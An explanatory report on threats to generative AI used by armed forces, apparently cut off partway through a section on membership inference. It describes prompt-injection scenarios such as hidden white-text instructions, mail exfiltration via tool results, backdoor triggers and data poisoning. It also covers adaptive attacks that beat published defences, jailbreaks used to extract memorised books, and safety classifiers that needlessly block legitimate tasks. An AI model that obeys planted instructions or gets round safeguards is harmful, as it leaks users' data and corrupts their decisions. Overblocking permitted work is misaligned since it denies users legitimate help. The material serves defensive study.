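# Cybersecurity of generative AI in defence: threats, assurance and bug bounty programmes

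## What armed forces use generative AI for, and what can be attacked

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Armed forces use it for staff work such as searching regulations, summarising reports and drafting plans, and some are now connecting it to intelligence and command systems. Cybersecurity here means stopping an adversary from extracting secrets from these systems, corrupting their output or turning them against their owners. The field covers attacks, the testing and approval of military systems before use, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

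### From input to output

Most of these products use a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a kind of foundation model, which means that its developer trained it on broad data and it suits many tasks with little further training. It produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Software first cuts the input into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, which transform them using the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. A step called self-attention blends into each token's list some information from other tokens in the input, so that "tank" gets different values after "fuel" than after "battle". Yorkman and Reith, in *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications* (2025), a survey from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, credit this step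 with much of the models' skill at handling context. At the top of the stack the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that can be lowered to make the top-scoring token more probable. For example, if the input were "The convoy leaves at" and the vocabulary held only "dawn", "noon" and "midnight", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at *T* = 1 would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

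This procedure does not look up when the convoy leaves. If the training text and the input make "dawn" the likely word, the model usually writes "dawn", and the text is just as fluent when that is wrong.

The model also receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the text of any attached report as a single sequence of tokens. Developers train models to favour the operator's instructions over whatever a document contains, but this is a learned tendency, not an enforced separation like the one between commands and data in a well-built database program. Prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, depends on the lack of such a separation.

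Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the model answers. In a common design, software splits a document store into passages ahead of time and computes a list of numbers for each, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software does the same for the question, finds the passages with the most similar lists and adds them to the model's input. This does not change the model's weights, but anyone who can edit the store can alter the text that RAG adds.

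The software around a model can let it use tools, such as a database query or a mail function, by describing them in the model's input. If the model's output contains a correctly formatted request for a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. A model that can use tools over several steps is an agent. The model only produces text, and the software performs actions such as sending mail, using whatever permissions someone has given it.

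### What is in use

The US Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, opened the GenAI.mil portal on 9 December 2025, initially with Google's Gemini for Government as its only model. In its launch announcement, the War Department (2025) said that the product included retrieval and a link to Google Search, and that it had certified every tool on the platform for Impact Level 5 (IL5). The department uses Impact Levels to grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL5 permits sensitive unclassified data, such as personnel records, but not secret material.

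Use grew quickly. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in June 2026 that the department had had 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million people now used the portal (DefenseScoop, 2026). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave the figure as almost 1.7 million on 2 July. At the end of August the department's figure was still 1.7 million unique users, out of more than 3 million personnel, according to MeriTalk. On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed its headline figure to a top department official. The August figure was cumulative, so if both numbers are right and count the same thing, more people used GenAI.mil in one September week than had used it in its first eight and a half months. New models and a change in counting may each explain part of the jump.

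OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined GenAI.mil on 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both have IL5 clearance. Work on the ChatGPT version had begun in February. A former defence official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that, to prepare such a model, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for it, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Formal approval for use is a separate, longer process. Officials on both sides also told Nextgov that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

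When the Department of War announced ChatGPT Mil, it listed chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are assistants that a user sets up with standing instructions. It described the work as "document-heavy". Grok for Government adds persistent projects and reusable "playbooks", according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* from the Air Force's Personnel Center. GenAI.mil also keeps chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Each of these features can store text for weeks before it enters a model's input again.

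The document store behind the portal is also growing. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the department's shared AI tools, used to operate a separate search engine called GAMECHANGER, with more than 50,000 defence policy documents. In June the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving this search into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. The office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November and kept its programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. Most of the documents use the older name.

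The extent of the portal's move from chat to agents is harder to determine. In the GAMECHANGER announcement, the CDAO reported "hundreds of thousands of AI agents". Days later Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, spoke of more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Yet in September an unnamed official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, "I can't build agents." The official also couldn't call the models from other software or connect GenAI.mil to the inbox. "Agent" probably refers to very different things here, from a saved set of instructions to a program that acts on live systems.

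Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the department's generative AI task force, said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The Army has also built a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that uses approved process guidance to answer recruiters' questions, such as which waiver an applicant needs.

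Less is public about classified networks. According to the War Department's May 2026 release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, eight companies have agreed to deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (IL6 and IL7): SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explained that IL6 holds information up to the secret level and that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent on 2 July, pressed the department on misuse and on how much Congress and the public learn about its use of AI. Edwards places GenAI.mil at these higher levels, but seems to confuse it with the May agreements. The department's releases put the portal's tools at IL5, and Edwards quotes Stanley as still "looking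 at" higher levels for it.

One named classified use is the Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, which combines intelligence and battlefield data for commanders and analysts and gives them access to LLMs from several developers. Michael told Vincent in September that the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, and that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Edwards reported that in the summer the department also launched Agent Network, a project meant to speed up battle management and targeting. So the reluctance to use GenAI.mil in combat applies to that one platform, and the department is pursuing AI for operations elsewhere.

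Other countries appear in these sources mostly as recipients of help with defending software. OpenAI has supported cyber-defence efforts in France, Germany and Poland and has given Ukraine access to tools that help identify software flaws, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*. This use differs from a chatbot for headquarters staff, but it also gives a model access to sensitive material, in this case knowledge of unrepaired flaws.

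### Privacy, security and accuracy

Section 1545 of the defence authorisation act for 2024, in U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), ordered the department to study AI-enabled military applications and their "vulnerabilities to the privacy, security, and accuracy". (Section 1542 of the same act concerns bug bounties.) The president signed the act on 22 December 2023, and the study was due within a year. That deadline fell almost a year before the GenAI.mil portal launched. Congress wanted the final report to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

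The section leaves the three words undefined, so the readings that follow are ordinary ones.

An LLM can breach privacy by memorising passages of its training text and reproducing them later, so a model trained on service members' medical files could repeat a diagnosis to a user with no right to see it. In 2025, Yorkman and Reith knew of no design that provably prevents such leaks. A defence official told Nextgov that ChatGPT Mil runs in an environment separate from the commercial model because sensitive unclassified data cannot go onto the commercial one. Separation alone does not determine whether users' questions may later be used as training text. It also does not prevent a subtler leak, which Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described to MeriTalk's defence readers as a hypothetical. A user could give a system maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment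 plans, each properly protected, and ask which units will struggle in the next 60 days. The answer would be an assessment of vulnerability that no source document contained. Lee works for a security vendor and cited no incident, but his reasoning is sound, because sources that each belong at IL5 can combine into an answer too sensitive for that level. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the department is launching a pilot that will use AI to manage classification, so software may soon help to decide how sensitive such an answer is.

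Security is about protecting against deliberate interference. Suppose a contractor's inspection report contains an instruction, in tiny white type, for any AI system to leave out the section on cracked rotor blades. A human reader would see a normal report, but an LLM would receive the hidden instruction with the rest of the text and might omit the cracks from its summary.

A model can give wrong answers even when no one has attacked it. Asked for the number of serviceable vehicles in a brigade, it may produce a plausible figure that appears in no report, an error known as hallucination. Yorkman and Reith point out that the confident tone makes users less likely to check. Retrieval helps by putting a relevant passage in the model's input, but if the passage comes from a false document, the answer will be based on false information. The department went further at the launch and credited retrieval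 and Google Search with making outputs reliable, but gave no error rate. Pressure to use the tools also matters. Another official who spoke to Vincent in September now turns away staff who have not put their work through AI at least once.

In 2023, Congress also asked the department to examine how several AI applications interact and what happens as they gain more freedom to act. Such interactions can spread errors. If one assistant's mistaken summary is saved in the document store, a second assistant can later retrieve it as a source, and by then the mistake looks like an official record.

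### Attackers and their points of access

Foreign intelligence services are the obvious adversary, and section 1544 of the same act names China and Russia. These services have money and patience, and they may plant something and leave it unused for years. Insiders start from a better position because they hold valid accounts and know which documents their colleagues rely on. More than 3 million people are eligible to use GenAI.mil, so the department has to expect that some will be disloyal and many more will be careless or have their passwords stolen.

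The remaining route of attack is through suppliers. A model developer, a cloud host or the maintainer of a small software library can do harm on purpose, but it is more likely that an intelligence service breaks into the supplier and attacks from there. Michael told Vincent that the department had been wrong to rely on one model. Using several models protects the department if one falls behind or becomes unavailable, but it also gives attackers more companies to target.

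The department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over permitted uses of its models. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted the models for all lawful purposes. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that a California federal court ruled against the government in August and an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September. The dispute is not evidence of a tampered model, so the designation does not belong under this heading despite its name.

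These attackers can reach a system at five points.

| Access point | What enters there | Who can reach it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Text from which the developer sets the weights | Anyone who publishes pages that developers collect; staff at the developer or a data vendor |
| Supply | Weights, software libraries, hosting, updates | Suppliers, and whoever has broken into them |
| Stored documents | Files, chat histories and saved instructions | Insiders; outsiders whose reports the organisation files |
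| Live input | Questions, uploads, web pages | The user; anyone who can send the user a document or publish a page |
| Tools | Results from databases, mail and other programs | Whoever controls a system that a tool queries |

In an invented example, a logistics officer on a divisional staff has to brief the commander every morning on which units are fit to move. Her document assistant is an LLM that searches a store of orders, policies and unit reports, accepts files she uploads, and can query the maintenance database and send mail. Most of these features have counterparts on GenAI.mil, though Vincent's official did not have the mail link in September.

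The earliest chance to attack comes long before she logs in, while the developer is gathering training text. An intelligence service publishes pages that pair the name of a vehicle type with reassuring statements about its condition. If enough of them get through the developer's filters, the finished model may tend to describe those vehicles as sound. An attacker with better access might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as the name of an exercise. At this stage the attacker does not know who will use the model or when, and nobody in the division can inspect the training text.

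Companies other than the developer host the model and write the software through which a staff officer uses it. An attacker who broke into one of them could replace the model's weights with an altered copy, but it may be more useful to copy the traffic instead. A month of the officer's questions, even without the answers, would show which units worry the staff and which routes they are considering.

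A clerk with permission to file reports can attack the document store without breaking in. One false report about a battalion, worded to match the questions officers usually ask, can appear in the assistant's input every time someone asks about that battalion. The report stays in the store until a person notices and removes it. The clerk could also include instructions to the model in the report, which would make it a prompt injection.

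A contractor's attachment enters through live input. The officer uploads it in good faith, so its author needs no account on any military network. A web page can also carry an attack if the assistant searches the internet, as Gemini on GenAI.mil does. Live input is the easiest of the five openings to try, and an attacker who fails can try again with different wording. The officer can also misuse it herself by asking for records she should not see.

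Tools give attackers another way to reach the assistant and can increase the damage they do. A database query may return a comment field in which a mechanic, or someone with a mechanic's password, has entered text meant to manipulate the model. If the model follows a planted instruction from any source, its next output may be a request to email the readiness table to an outside address. Whether the email is sent depends on the mail function's permissions and on whether a person has to approve each message. Even without tools, the same instruction can corrupt the morning's summary, and the officer would have to check the unit reports to find out.

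## Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A planted instruction can harm the logistics officer only if the model follows it. Developers train models not to follow such instructions and add filters around the models. In tests of the best models, these measures now stop nearly every attack, but researchers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence have usually beaten it.

### One sequence of tokens

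Web developers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Many sites built database queries by pasting a visitor's input into a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a search box could make the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the developer send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. The command contains a placeholder for the input, and the database treats whatever fills it as a value, even if it reads like a command.

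In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a cure like the one for SQL injection, because LLMs only predict the next token.

The software does label the parts of the input. Special tokens typically mark where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request and the retrieved text begin. But these labels pass through the same layers as every other token, and they work only through what the model learned about them in training. If *s* is the system prompt, *u* the request and *d* the document, the model computes

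$$P(\text{next token} \mid s, u, d)$$

and the document influences the output by the same route as the operator's instructions. It has to, because a summary that did not depend on the document would be useless. An attacker who controls *d* needs a wording that makes one particular output likely, such as a request to the mail function. Training can make such wordings harder to find, but there are far too many possible wordings for anyone to check that none remain.

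It also isn't always clear which sentences a model should follow. If the officer uploads a checklist and asks the assistant to work through it, she wants it to follow instructions in the file, but not if she uploads a contractor's report and asks for a summary. The same sentence could appear in both files. The cases differ in her request and in how much she trusts each author, and the model may have no reliable information about the author.

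David C prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers LLMs "inherently confusable". He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM. He also fears that prompt injection could follow the pattern of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases but most of their owners had not yet fixed the flaw.

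### Attackers and victims

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat. The victim is usually the operator, because the attacker wants the model to ignore the operator's standing instructions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that customer-facing chatbots can leak sensitive operational details this way. On a military network the attacker needs an account, so he is either an insider or someone with a stolen password. What he gains depends on the assistant's permissions. He'll find little that he couldn't have opened himself if the assistant searches with his permissions, but he may find a great deal if it uses a shared account that can read everything.

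In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document that someone else's assistant reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing the recruiter's model to approve him. A company bidding for a defence contract could try the same if officials use an assistant to score bids. The victims are the user and her organisation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) list the likely damage: leaked private data, changed or deleted files, and unauthorised emails.

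In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's safeguards. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines a jailbreak as an input built to bypass safety mechanisms so that the model disregards its policy. The user gains forbidden content, such as help with a weapon or a phishing campaign, and the harm usually falls on the public. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, so any number of unskilled people can use one that a skilled person has found.

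People can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Shortly after Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed list of what the safeguards should stop.

Indirect injection is probably the worst of these attacks for a headquarters, because it gives an outsider some of an insider's access through the account of someone who has done nothing wrong.

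### Defences in and around the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The training examples contain conflicts, such as one between the system prompt and a retrieved page, and the developer rewards output that follows the higher-ranking source. A related method trains the model on examples of attacks. Both methods require changing the model's weights, so an armed force that rents a model gets the ranking the developer chose. The training need not make a model less useful. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama-3.3 70B completed 57% of the ordinary tasks, while MetaSecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injection, completed 73%. The training is weak against impersonation, in which an attacker writes a document that looks as if part of it came from the operator. One of the team's automated methods used impersonation in most of its attacks on models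 trained this way.

Marking takes fewer resources because it changes only the input. Spotlighting uses special marks to separate instructions from untrusted text and tells the model which part to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Microsoft uses spotlighting along with other protections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking adds a few tokens and makes most models almost no less useful, although spotlighting cut Llama's share of completed tasks from 57% to 39%. Marking fails when the attacker presents the harmful step as required by the user's own task, because drawing the model's attention to that task then doesn't help.

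A classifier is a separate model that reads the input or output and blocks whatever it scores as dangerous. Most of the classifiers Nasr and colleagues tested were small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. They miss injections that read like routine office business. A note asking for a log entry or a message to a coordinator looks harmless out of context, and a classifier strict enough to stop it would also block a lot of real correspondence. Military text is likely to make this harder, since orders and procedures consist largely of instructions.

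Classifiers against jailbreaks have a similar drawback, because they also block legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. When the classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. If they are, roughly half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. The blocked tasks include penetration testing, which is normal work for a military cyber unit. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser limits.

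### Attacks adapted to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and twelve co-authors, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought that researchers were testing such defences too gently. Most published evaluations used a fixed list of known attacks, or a general-purpose algorithm that nobody had adjusted to the defence. The team took twelve published defences and attacked each with at least one of four methods, chosen to suit it:

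- The gradient method uses a model's internal values to estimate which changes to the tokens would bring the attack closer to success.
- In the reinforcement-learning method, an LLM writes an attack, sees the result and a score, and tries again for five rounds. The scores then adjust its weights, so it learns to attack that particular defence.
- The search method keeps a pool of promising attempts. One LLM rewrites them, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and the process runs for up to 800 queries.
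- The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Attackers' success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the adapted attacks raised them above 90% for most of the twelve. The rate against spotlighting and sandwiching rose from as little as 1% with a fixed attack to more than 95%, and the rate against MetaSecAlign, which relies on training, rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case the team tried. Among the jailbreak defences, the rates were 100% against Circuit Breakers, which relies on training, and 98% against RPO, a protective prompt that an algorithm tunes against known attacks.

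Two defences depended on something the attacker was not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and treats the text as an attack if the model does not repeat the word. The team's attacks got past this check and still made the main model switch to a different task, which it performed with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool requests both times. It failed to stop 76% of attacks on Llama, and 95% once the attackers knew how it worked.

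Eight of the defences were tested against the search method in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles mail, chat and travel, and an attacker plants text in the results its tools return. The figures for seven of them, and for no defence, show each defence's drawbacks as well as its strength. "Fixed attack" is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
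|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Without any defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A buyer who saw only the first result would have thought the model was safe.

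Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than these results support. Nasr and colleagues write that marking protects a model no better than having no defence, but spotlighting reduced the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They warn that results vary a lot between runs and expect a larger budget to close the gap. They also write that all the classifiers substantially reduce usefulness, but PromptGuard hardly reduced it, perhaps because it blocked so little. PIGuard showed the clearest trade-off, resisting attacks better than the other classifiers but reducing the number of tasks Gemini completed by almost half.

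Human contestants as a group broke all 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both they and the automated search method attempted, while the search method broke 69%. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search method did.

These attackers could see how the system responded, and the search method also received the classifiers' confidence scores, advantages that a real attacker might lack. The team defends this on the usual security principle that a defence should hold against someone who knows its design and has plenty of computing power. But a foreign agent who sends one document into a closed military network may never see what the model did with it. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a test in which an LLM attacker changes its approach after each response. When only its first attempt was counted,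 0–1% of attacks succeeded. That is some reassurance, but perhaps not much, because GenAI.mil runs government editions of commercial products, so an intelligence service can rehearse on the public editions and send only what worked there. It is uncertain how often such an attack would also work on the government editions.

The team left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text. Attacks on such designs were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs restrict what the agent can do with tools and data and suit fewer tasks.

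### Developers' tests since then

Developers now use adaptive attackers of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trains through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI did this partly because its latest models had already reached the ceiling of the commonly used robustness tests. Image recognition offers a precedent for expecting this to help. Nasr and colleagues note that training against attacks in that field gave meaningful protection only when the training process kept producing new attacks on the current model, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

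Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on prompt injection, and its models' resistance has improved quickly. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Later Claude models came close to the maximum score on the older Gray Swan benchmark, so Anthropic switched to a newer one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results from July. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in 5.5%. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

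According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the newer benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A large set of good attacks is better than a small one, but if nobody rewrites them for the model under test, a low score doesn't show whether the model would resist attacks adapted to it, which is the question Nasr and colleagues raised.

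Results also depend on the model's environment and safeguards. Anthropic reported that in a web browser, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. VentureBeat reported that safeguards lowered the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and adds that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that injection may never be fully solved.

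Another reported attack success rate of zero did not hold for a new attack. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting of its programming agent Claude Code in which an automatic check replaces requests for the user's permission. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported that no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a researcher who specialises in such flaws, then designed an attack for Auto Mode that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026). Rehberger's sample was small, but even a few successes prove that the firm's result applied only to the attacks it had tried.

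*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the model, which give 99.99% robustness against direct injection attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If these are shares of attacks resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. An assistant that reads thousands of outside documents a day needs a better rate, or strict limits on what a successful attack can do.

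The newest comparison is a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. Google's models did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic's models were close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open-weight models did much worse. The rate was 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed some of the tests with NVIDIA, but NVIDIA's model came last, so there is no obvious sign of favour.

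The gap matters to armed forces because open-weight models are attractive for closed networks, where they can run without any connection to their developer. Anyone who installs an open model has to supply the filters that a commercial host would normally add. NVIDIA is one of the eight companies that agreed in May to deploy technology on the US Defense Department's classified networks, though the announcement did not commit the department to Nemotron.

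### Models that allies train together

Allies may want a shared model without showing each other their files. Federated learning is a way to build one. Every country starts with the same model, trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. A central server combines them, usually as an average

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ are the weights from country *k*, $n_k$ is the amount of data it used and *n* is the total. The server returns the result to everyone, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

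*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks in such an arrangement. Its authors are from two South Korean universities and a defence research institute. The paper is a perspective piece without experiments, so it offers no evidence of how likely or damaging these risks would be.

The most direct risk is the leakage of secrets. A member of the alliance, or someone who has broken into its systems, could repeatedly question the shared model about matters such as missile locations, have experts check the answers and refine the questions. Another member might free-ride, withholding its own data but using what the model has learned from everyone else's. The shared model then lacks that country's knowledge, and the allies trust each other less. An attacker could also cause disruption by using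 crafted prompts to introduce subtle errors of reasoning about missions or equipment, comparing the shared model with a private copy to refine the attack. Finally, a member could spread misinformation by putting false claims into its training data or altering the weights it sends.

Lee and colleagues call all four prompt injection, which is broader than the term's usual meaning. They distinguish injection from data poisoning because injection happens after a model is in use, yet the misinformation they describe enters during training. Free riding needs no malicious text. Repeated questioning is closer to training-data extraction, in which an attacker makes a model reproduce text it was trained on. Only disruption involves injection as usually understood, and their account of it also includes tampering with the shared model.

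The distinction affects which defence would work. Ranking instructions by source doesn't address false data from an ally, and a hostile document that a user uploads later would get past a check of the contributed weights. Lee and colleagues propose having LLMs act as attackers and defenders against each other, supervised by military experts, followed by continuous monitoring and jointly drafted security rules. They also warn that the effects of one injection could spread through the whole federation. However, an injection doesn't change the model's weights, so it could reach an ally's copy through training only if someone saved the corrupted output and trained on it.

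## How models leak secrets, and how models themselves are stolen

Lee and colleagues feared that an ally could question a shared model about missile locations. The ally would learn something only if the model had memorised some of its training text and the right questions could extract it. Assistants can also leak the documents they search and the questions staff type into them. An adversary may instead prefer to steal the whole model.

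### Text memorised in training

Training adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting each next token in the training text. General patterns are enough to predict most text, but they can't predict a phone number or a map reference. The model can only learn to predict such a string by storing it in its weights, which is called memorisation.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for memorisation. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its known training text and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The probability of an exact match is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If each correct token has a probability of 99%, the model will produce all 50 about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, this falls to about 0.5%, so the test only finds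 text that the model has memorised very well.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without seeing its weights. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive. Later work found that models memorise more when they are larger and when text is repeated in their training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and others made an early ChatGPT model leak training text by asking it to repeat a single word for ever. In one case it produced slightly over 4,000 characters of that text. The standard test for memorisation requires a model to complete a passage, which chatbots rarely do, so the training that turned the model into a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

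Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used a jailbreak that sends randomly garbled versions of a request until one gets through. A passage counted as extracted only if it matched the book almost word for word for at least 100 words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

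| Model | Garbled requests sent | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model and reported its best run, so the table doesn't rank the models. Most attempts on the other books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. A novel published after the models' training ended yielded nothing, as expected. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the rest may still be in its weights. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the procedure still worked on some systems 90 days after the team warned the companies.

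Tests on famous novels are a poor guide to whether a model would leak a secret report, because copies of the novels are all over the internet, while the report may appear in the training data once. The team also knew how each book began and could check the output against the real text. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a convincing scene with the right characters, but none of it counted as a match. A foreign intelligence officer who got a similar passage out of a military model couldn't tell, without the original, whether it came from the training data or was made up.

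Military writing is repetitive. A code name or radio frequency may recur in hundreds of orders, and anyone who knows the standard format of an order can supply its opening words. Yorkman and Reith expect a model trained on classified data to be classified too, but worry that someone may later use it outside its original context. The obvious remedy is to remove the secrets before training, except where the model's task requires them.

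### Membership inference

Sometimes the presence of a document in the training data is itself a secret. Suppose a foreign ministry suspects that American intelligence has obtained one of its memos. If the ministry could show that the intelligence files used to train a model included the memo, it would know it had a leak, even without extracting any of the memo's text.

Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data. The attacker computes a score, often from the probability the model assigns to the text, and labels the record a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of actual members labelled as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members labelled as members.

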